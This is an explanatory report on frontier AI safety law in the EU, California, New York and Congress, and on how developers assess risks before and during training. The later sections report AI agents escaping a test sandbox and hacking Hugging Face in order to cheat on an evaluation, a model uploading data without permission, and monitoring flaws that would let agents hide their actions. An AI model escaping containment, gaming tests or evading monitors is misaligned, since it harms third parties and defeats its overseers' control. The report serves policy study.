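A signatory must first finish a safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework describes when the company will run evaluations during a model's life, which risk tiers it uses, who is responsible for each risk, and how outsiders' views affect the decision to proceed. It also includes an estimate of when the company's models will reach a higher tier than they have so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

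The company then identifies each model's risks. It must always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI promised risk tiers for the same four in its Frontier Governance Framework. The company must also search for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

To analyze risk, the company gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as research on how attackers work, and runs model evaluations, which have their own quality requirements in the Code. It also models the routes to harm, estimates how probable and severe the harm is, and collects information from the model's use after release.

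The next step is the risk acceptance determination. The signatory must already have defined measurable, capability-based tiers for each risk, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It compares the analysis with those tiers, allows a safety margin for error, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

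This commitment resembles an outcome rule, but the company chooses the limit. Two signatories could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions, and both comply with the Code. However, signatories must justify their criteria to the AI Office in writing, including any very permissive tier, and no American state requires as much.

Everything goes into a Safety and Security Model Report. It has to contain:

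- a description of the model and how it behaves;
- the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of the risk identification, analysis and mitigation;
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none;
- changes in the wider risk landscape that the model may bring about.

The second item makes the report more useful than a list of scores. Suppose a company considers a model acceptable because novices still fail at one step in making a toxin. The company must state that its judgment depends on this failure. If a later study shows novices completing the step, both the company and the AI Office will know that the case for release has weakened, and the company must update its report. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

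The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding, so a model could be in public use for three weeks before the regulator sees the full report. Even without the extension, officials have no set time to read the report before release. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

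### What a company that has not signed must show

Signing the Code is optional, but Article 55 applies either way. A provider that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information. Meta declined to sign that month, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

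A company that hasn't signed the Code still needs evidence of state-of-the-art evaluation, documented adversarial testing, a systemic risk assessment, mitigation, incident tracking and security. It has some freedom over its methods, doesn't have to use the Code's report format, and hasn't promised to stop at a tier it chose itself. But it has to persuade the Commission that its alternative is adequate, and it is less certain than a signatory about what will be accepted. Judging that alternative is closer to substantive review than checking whether a signatory sent its report on time.

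### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It was a compromise after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control.

The law has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments.

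Under the revenue test, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells almost nothing could train one of the world's most capable models and remain in the lower tier. Its report on the model would have to include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. Revenue is a poor measure of whether a company can build something dangerous, though it is easy to verify and legislators probably wanted to spare small companies.

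The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not include large-scale manipulation, which the EU Code requires developers to assess.

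A large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten topics. They include:

- how it sets and assesses capability thresholds;
- which mitigations it applies as a result, and how it reviews them when deciding on release or extensive internal use;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
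- how it manages risks from its own internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The remaining topics cover standards, updates to the framework, incidents and internal governance.

Accounts differ on how much the law requires. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards and include independent assessments. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described a much weaker duty, saying that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

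The committee's reading fits the law's wording better, because "describes how" imposes only a duty to describe the developer's approach to third-party assessment. A developer that wrote "we use outside evaluators only when we consider it useful" would have addressed the topic. "We do not assess this" would less clearly be enough, since the law also requires the developer to implement its framework, and a document that manages nothing would hardly count as a framework. A court might accept the first statement and reject the second.

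The law also requires a developer to follow its published framework. If a company commits in that framework to withholding any model above a certain threshold until particular safeguards are in place, releasing such a model without them would break the law. A finding that a model exceeds the threshold then blocks its release, but only because the company made that commitment.

The company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, but this provision doesn't require it to publish them before it acts. It could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. Customers, employees and journalists would notice, which may well deter a well-known company, but the company's main legal duty would be to disclose the change.

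For each new or substantially modified model, the developer publishes a transparency report before or at release. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card. A large developer that used no third-party evaluators can apparently comply by saying so.

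Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't receive these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But unlike in the EU, no regulator automatically receives the unredacted assessment of a model about to be released.

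### New York drops its ban on unreasonable risk

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined documentation requirements with an outcome rule, since removed, that prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the entire original article with a new one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new article contains no ban based on a model's risk and no duty to obtain an audit.

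The replacement is close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk, and nearly the same list of framework topics. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. The law also shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours.

If the original ban had been in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company had rated Critical for cyberattack but judged safe enough with safeguards, New York could have argued that the remaining risk was still unreasonable. A court would then have had to consider the safeguards themselves. Under the amended law, the main questions would have been whether OpenAI followed its framework, published the required summaries and described its risks honestly. Evidence that the safeguards were weak would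 have mattered only if it showed that OpenAI had failed to do one of these things.

Reasonable arguments support the amendment. "Unreasonable risk" has no agreed measure, so a developer could have spent months on an assessment without knowing whether a court would share its judgement. Using the same definitions in both states also saves companies from running two compliance programmes. But courts in negligence cases have long decided what is reasonable without a numerical threshold. The ban would also have applied when a developer knows that a release is dangerous and goes ahead for commercial reasons, which is the case where a process duty is weakest.

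S. 8828 still mentions care in its findings, which say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. *California SB 53* (2025) contains almost the same sentence. In both laws the sentence is a statement of intent, while the operative sections deal with frameworks, reports and incidents. A court might use it to interpret an unclear provision, but it doesn't create a separate duty to be careful.

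The one flat prohibition still in New York's version bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not what its models can do. A company could therefore lose its right to operate a model because of missing ownership details, but not because of an alarming test result.

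New York's most important difference from California may turn out to be its new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office can adopt rules to implement the article and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. S. 8828's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but the article has no standard format for test results and lets each developer define its own thresholds. The office could standardize some of this without another statute. It probably couldn't restore the release ban, since its power is to implement the article and add to what developers disclose.

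Both states also account for marginal risk in their definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information a model provides if it is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This gives a developer a legitimate reason to leave a textbook recipe out of its risk assessment. The exclusion is open to dispute, though, because a model that gathers scattered public facts and corrects a user's mistakes may be much more helpful than the separate facts.

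Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, whose main duties start in 2028. CalMatters describes it and New York's law as similar to California's SB 53.

The table covers the three regimes whose main duties are in force or begin in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models presumed to have systemic risk above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Developers above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
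| When the duty applies | Notice within two weeks; model report by market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Framework in place continuously; report before or at release; internal-use summaries about every three months | Same as California, from January 2027 |
| What must be documented | Framework, technical file, risk analysis, acceptance decision and reasons | Framework; summaries of risk assessments, results and outside involvement | Same, with framework topics "in detail", plus an ownership statement |
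| Who receives it | AI Office; the public may get summaries | The public; state emergency office for internal use and incidents | The public; financial services department for internal use, incidents and ownership |
| Is an audit required? | The Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions | No, but the framework must cover use of third parties | No, but the framework must cover use of third parties |
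| Does a finding block release? | Under the Code, yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable by its own criteria | Only if the developer's framework does so | Only if the developer's framework does so |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the most pro-regulatory US state proposals failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The veto of SB 1047 and the rewriting of RAISE both fit this pattern. But by late 2026, proposals with stronger powers had returned at the federal level and in California.

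### The FRONTIER Act and the voluntary accord

Congress has not enacted a comparable law. The bill that has attracted the most attention is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

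The bill as introduced mostly sets process requirements. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says it would require developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, write plans for severe risks, disclose safety incidents and let independent verification organisations review their work. The independent review requirement goes beyond current California and New York laws. The requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

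The bill appears to count a company's spending as part of its size. A supporter quoted in an announcement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte praised the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments". This would help the bill cover well-funded laboratories with little revenue, because they can't train a leading model without spending heavily on research.

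The White House has instead relied on an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and focuses on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but allows for later regulation. Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing".

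The White House's SI Force (Super Intelligence Force) has since given the accord something like a timetable. Frontier developers have until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A deadline can put real pressure on companies that want good relations with the government. But because the accord is voluntary, it creates no statutory duty that a court could enforce if a company misses the date or shows its auditor very little.

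### Stronger federal bills

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the proposals became tougher within weeks. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

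These combine process and outcome rules. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing scheme in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the voluntary system and a licence differ less in practice than in name, although a statute would give developers written criteria and probably a way to appeal.

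Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans and model reports, and accept regular review by outside evaluators. The policy framework on which Anthropic based the draft applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

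It would let the government block a model's release only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek the block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order it.

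The draft thus uses harm thresholds very similar to those that define what a developer must assess under SB 53 as a trigger for stopping a release. The word "risk" is hard to apply because the summary gives no probability at which a foreseeable catastrophe would meet that trigger. Baker Botts points out that the incidents laboratories have recently disclosed caused no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. That is relevant to how often such harm occurs, but it wouldn't establish whether a release meets the proposed trigger, which concerns future harm.

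None of these drafts is close to becoming law. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan then reworked the bill. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to a *Politico* report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

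### Would a federal law replace the state ones?

Federal law could preempt, or displace, the state documentation requirements described above. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those three areas cover most of SB 53 and RAISE. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized".

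On November 19, Trahan published a summary that changes this to floor preemption, under which the federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills, none of which would override stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

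A federal floor would leave stricter state laws in force, so someone would have to decide which law is stricter. Suppose the federal rule required a full model report and gave companies ten days to report an incident, while a state accepted a summary but required incident reports within three days. A court comparing the laws provision by provision would uphold the state's deadline but not its rule on summaries. If it compared them as a whole, it could judge either one stricter. A bill that doesn't specify the method of comparison would leave developers uncertain about which documents they had to produce.

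The industry argues for one rulebook on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, and the same analysis counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. It is therefore of little help in estimating what three similar laws on frontier documentation cost a handful of very large companies.

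The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. None of these measures is a statute, so developers would be unwise to treat SB 53 as suspended.

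### California's proposal for standards set by the state

California began planning a stricter law while Congress debated whether to override the state's existing one. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November.

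Its central recommendation is that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This addresses the weakness that the Assembly committee had identified in SB 53. Developers must currently describe their own thresholds and keep to them, and under the proposal they would also have to meet the state's standards. Independent testing and verification would take place throughout training, development and deployment.

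That would remove much of the incentive to promise little. How much it would improve safety depends on the standards, which don't exist yet. A state agency could adopt a process standard, such as "test for cyberattack capability before release," or an outcome rule, such as "do not release a model that can do the following," and call either one a baseline. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's standards would refer to national and international ones, so California might borrow much from existing practice.

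It is also unclear which companies the requirements would cover. The governor's announcement refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow", but according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, the requirements apply to major developers of advanced models. The narrower reading is more consistent with SB 53, and applying frontier testing rules to every small company that uses AI would be hard to justify.

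Several recommendations would add requirements for developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. That limit would be a substantive restriction, and the computing power disclosures would give officials some of the information they need to set it.

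The most publicized recommendation is an emergency shutdown power. Officials could order a developer to halt a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

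This would let California act on a finding of danger, which SB 53 does not, but it is meant for emergencies, not as a routine check before release. A model that gave moderately skilled attackers substantial help, with no particular attack in prospect, might never meet the imminent-threat standard, so the baseline standards would have to deal with it.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026, and Newsom has raised the possibility of a special session. His term is nearly over, so a bill that takes months to pass, as is usual, would go to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

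## What can be assessed before and during training?

Before training begins, a developer can assess only its older models, forecasts and plans. These don't reliably show what the finished model will be able to do, but they can show whether the developer is ready for a more dangerous model than it expects. During training, the developer can test intermediate versions, although a dangerous capability may appear between tests.

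### What a developer knows before it starts

An assessment can start with the last model the developer tested. If that model came close to a capability threshold, a successor trained with more compute will probably cross it, but the old results don't show by how much. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. An improvement was predictable, but Sol's score gave no particular reason to expect one that large.

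Gaps in the old tests also carry over to the new assessment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

A developer can also train smaller models in the same way as the planned one, to forecast its performance and to find faults in the training method while they are still easy to fix. When OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026, it used smaller-scale training to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

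The training plan is also evidence of what the model will be able to do. It states how much compute the developer will use, which tasks the developer will reward and which tools the model will have. A plan to reward a model for finding software flaws is a good reason to expect it to be better at hacking, regardless of the forecasts.

Security and containment are easier to check in advance than capabilities, because the computers exist before the model does. A developer can let its current models try to break out of the environment that will hold the next one. OpenAI did this during a pause in training in September 2026. Its agents found previously unknown flaws in its defences, which the company fixed before resuming training on October 1, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Such a test is limited because the next model may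 be better at escaping than the current ones.

Finally, a developer can commit in advance to stop training if tests produce certain results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies that include conditions for halting development when safeguards are inadequate. To be useful, a commitment has to specify the test, the result that triggers a halt, the person who can order it and what must change before training resumes. These points are much easier to agree on before the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

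### How well can developers forecast capabilities?

Developers can forecast one thing well, which is how accurately a model will predict text. They usually express this as perplexity. If a model assigns probability p to each word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text of N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, the logarithm of perplexity, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

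Safety concerns are about a model's particular skills, and inferring these from perplexity is much less certain than predicting perplexity itself. David Owen, of the research group Epoch AI, measured part of that uncertainty in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). He used models' results to forecast the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The forecasts missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score across a set of difficult tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks.

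If a developer forecasts that its next model will solve 30% of a set of cyberattack problems, and its threshold is 45%, a typical error of 18 points means it can't rule out crossing the threshold. Owen's figures come from older models and ordinary benchmark tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how far off a forecast about weapons or hacking might be today.

The error is larger partly because many dangerous tasks take many steps. If a model completes each of 20 independent steps with probability 0.8, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time (0.8^20). If its reliability at each step rises to 0.95, it completes the task about 36% of the time (0.95^20). A forecaster who looks only at completed tasks will see scores near zero in every small model and have almost nothing to extrapolate from. Scoring each step separately would reveal the improvement earlier, provided the tester knows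 what the steps are.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI nevertheless proposes perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for shared capability thresholds in regulation. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The second limitation is serious because a developer could make a model far better at hacking with little change in its perplexity.

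Signatories of the EU code already have to estimate when their models will reach a higher risk tier. Errors of this size suggest that signatories should use such estimates to decide how soon and how often to test, rather than to justify skipping a test.

### Testing intermediate versions

A developer saves checkpoints during training and can test them as it would a finished model. The usual trigger for a test is an increase in compute since the last assessment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute also accounts for better methods. If a new technique gets twice as much from each operation, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 2 × 10^26.

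Suppose a developer's last assessed model used 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the developer must test at each fourfold increase. It now plans a run of 4 × 10^26 operations.

- First test: 4 × 2.5 × 10^25 = 10^26 operations.
- Second test: 4 × 10^26 operations, which is the end of the run.

The developer therefore tests only once before training is complete. Suppose the model learns to write working attacks on hardened software at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Another 2.8 × 10^26 operations, or 70% of the run, will pass before the next test. In a 100-day run at constant speed, the model would have this ability from day 30, but the next test would be on day 100.

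If a model is tested each time its training compute grows k-fold, and the last test falls at the end of the run, the run uses 1 − 1/k of its compute between the last two tests.

| Test at every | Tests for this run, including the last | Final gap as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold increase | 2 | 75% |
| Twofold increase | 4 | 50% |
| 1.41-fold increase | 8 | 29% |

The test at the end of training may still detect the danger before release, but that is too late if someone has already stolen a checkpoint, staff have started using one, or the model has attacked another computer. Between tests, the developer has to rely on security, containment and monitoring.

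It is unclear how large a jump in capability can occur between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The essay infers that a threefold increase or less could change a model's risk. That is plausible, but it is based on a single, general ability, and if tests were run at every fourfold increase in compute, at least one would fall within a fivefold increase. However, that test might find the new ability only half formed, which would make it easy to dismiss.

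Compute is also an incomplete trigger for testing. A short period of reinforcement learning or access to better tools can add a dangerous skill for a small part of the original training cost, so a schedule should include tests after major changes like these. Early checkpoints may perform badly only because they have not been fine-tuned. OpenAI's first framework dealt with this by fine-tuning a version of the model for the dangerous capability and testing that version. The extra fine-tuning makes each test slower and more expensive, and a sound result also requires enough trials.

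### Why release is too late

If a law requires an assessment only before release, a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without assessing it. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed that a model can attack an outside company before its release.

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, with weakened guardrails, in an environment it believed to be isolated. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, they were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. The evaluation, meant to measure danger, was itself dangerous. No customer had asked for the attack, and safeguards on a public version would not have stopped it.

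California concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is consistent with the law's definitions, under which a break-in at another company need not count as a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

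There have been other such incidents. On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour during training or evaluation. In one, a model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI cautioned that the reports did not show how often such misbehaviour happens.

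SB 53 gives the state some information about unreleased models through the summaries that large developers send it, normally every three months, on the risks of internal use. But a developer doesn't have to submit a summary before internal use begins. If a company finishes a model the day after sending a summary, its staff and automated systems can work with the model for three months before the next one is due.

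The duty also covers only the assessments that a developer performs. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its risk assessment process to models released outside the company, and to internal use only "in some cases", in connection with models that circumvent oversight. A state official who reads the summaries may therefore learn little about an internal model that does not circumvent oversight but is very good at designing pathogens. It is debatable whether running a model in a test, as OpenAI did in July, counts as internal use.

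OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. It wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, likewise concludes that California will have to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. These changes would help officials learn from an escape, but not necessarily prevent the first one. Prevention would require an assessment before training or internal use.

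### From notice to approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes phasing in risk assessments before training. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As models became more capable, the notice would grow into a risk assessment with evidence of the expected capabilities and risks, information security details, and testing plans. Outside assessors could comment on the assessment or carry it out themselves. Eventually, companies might need the regulator's approval before starting a run, as is already required for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Governments could make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance.

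The gradual approach would let officials read several notices before they had to refuse anything. It also fits the evidence, since a notice requires no judgement about what the model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* would start with authorisation, so it would need a competent agency from the first day.

Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each. That assumption looks less reliable in late 2026. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and future versions of GPT-6. A law would have to specify whether each of these counts as a new run. If so, the regulator could face frequent applications. Otherwise, a company could add dangerous skills to a model the regulator approved long ago.

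Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more demanding proposal on November 30, 2026. It would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Representative Greg Casar considers this inadequate and wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

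InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. A company that waits alone loses time to its rivals, which may explain why its own wait is shorter. But two weeks leaves little time to find the kind of failure that OpenAI discovered only through internal use, and a waiting period protects people only if someone tests the model during it.

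The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Evidence gathered before training could hardly ever meet that standard, because the model that might cause the catastrophe would not yet exist.

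### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it in terms of deployment, as the industries that developed the method generally have. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. In a safety case for training, the developer has to show instead that the run itself is safe under its own safeguards, even if the finished model would not be safe to release.

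On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Their three parts are alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as intended; containment; and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended checking training tasks for rewards that encourage cheating, attacking its own sandboxes with checkpoints from the current run, and keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Using current checkpoints partly solves the problem that older models may be too weak to find flaws in the sandboxes.

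OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He approved of requiring several senior people to sign off on a run, and wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto as well.

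By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use or from internal use to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also trains frontier models without live internet access. A safety case might claim that no model in a training run will attack an outside computer. The evidence might be that the cluster has no internet connection, that strong models failed to escape from it, and that monitors would alert staff if one tried.

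The hard part of the argument is explaining why a model stronger than any of the testers would also fail or be caught. Monitoring helps only if it is fast enough. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent that can find new software flaws could do a lot in an hour. The September guidelines recommend pausing the run automatically after a serious alert, which would be safer but would cause some unnecessary stops.

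A developer can also be wrong about its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A safety case that cited the monitoring without an outside test would have looked stronger than it was.

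### Cost, secrecy and guesswork

Belfield thinks a pre-training assessment would add little to the burden on companies, because they already assess risks when they plan an expensive training run. This is probably true of the paperwork, but the safeguards that the assessment leads to are a much larger burden. Where it applies, OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to inference compute (the computing power needed to run a model). Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

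These costs are a stronger objection to acting alone than to a common rule. OpenAI complained that its September pause had hurt it competitively, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A legal duty would impose similar delays on every developer it covered. It wouldn't slow developers in other countries, and President Trump has cited China's progress in arguing for lighter rules.

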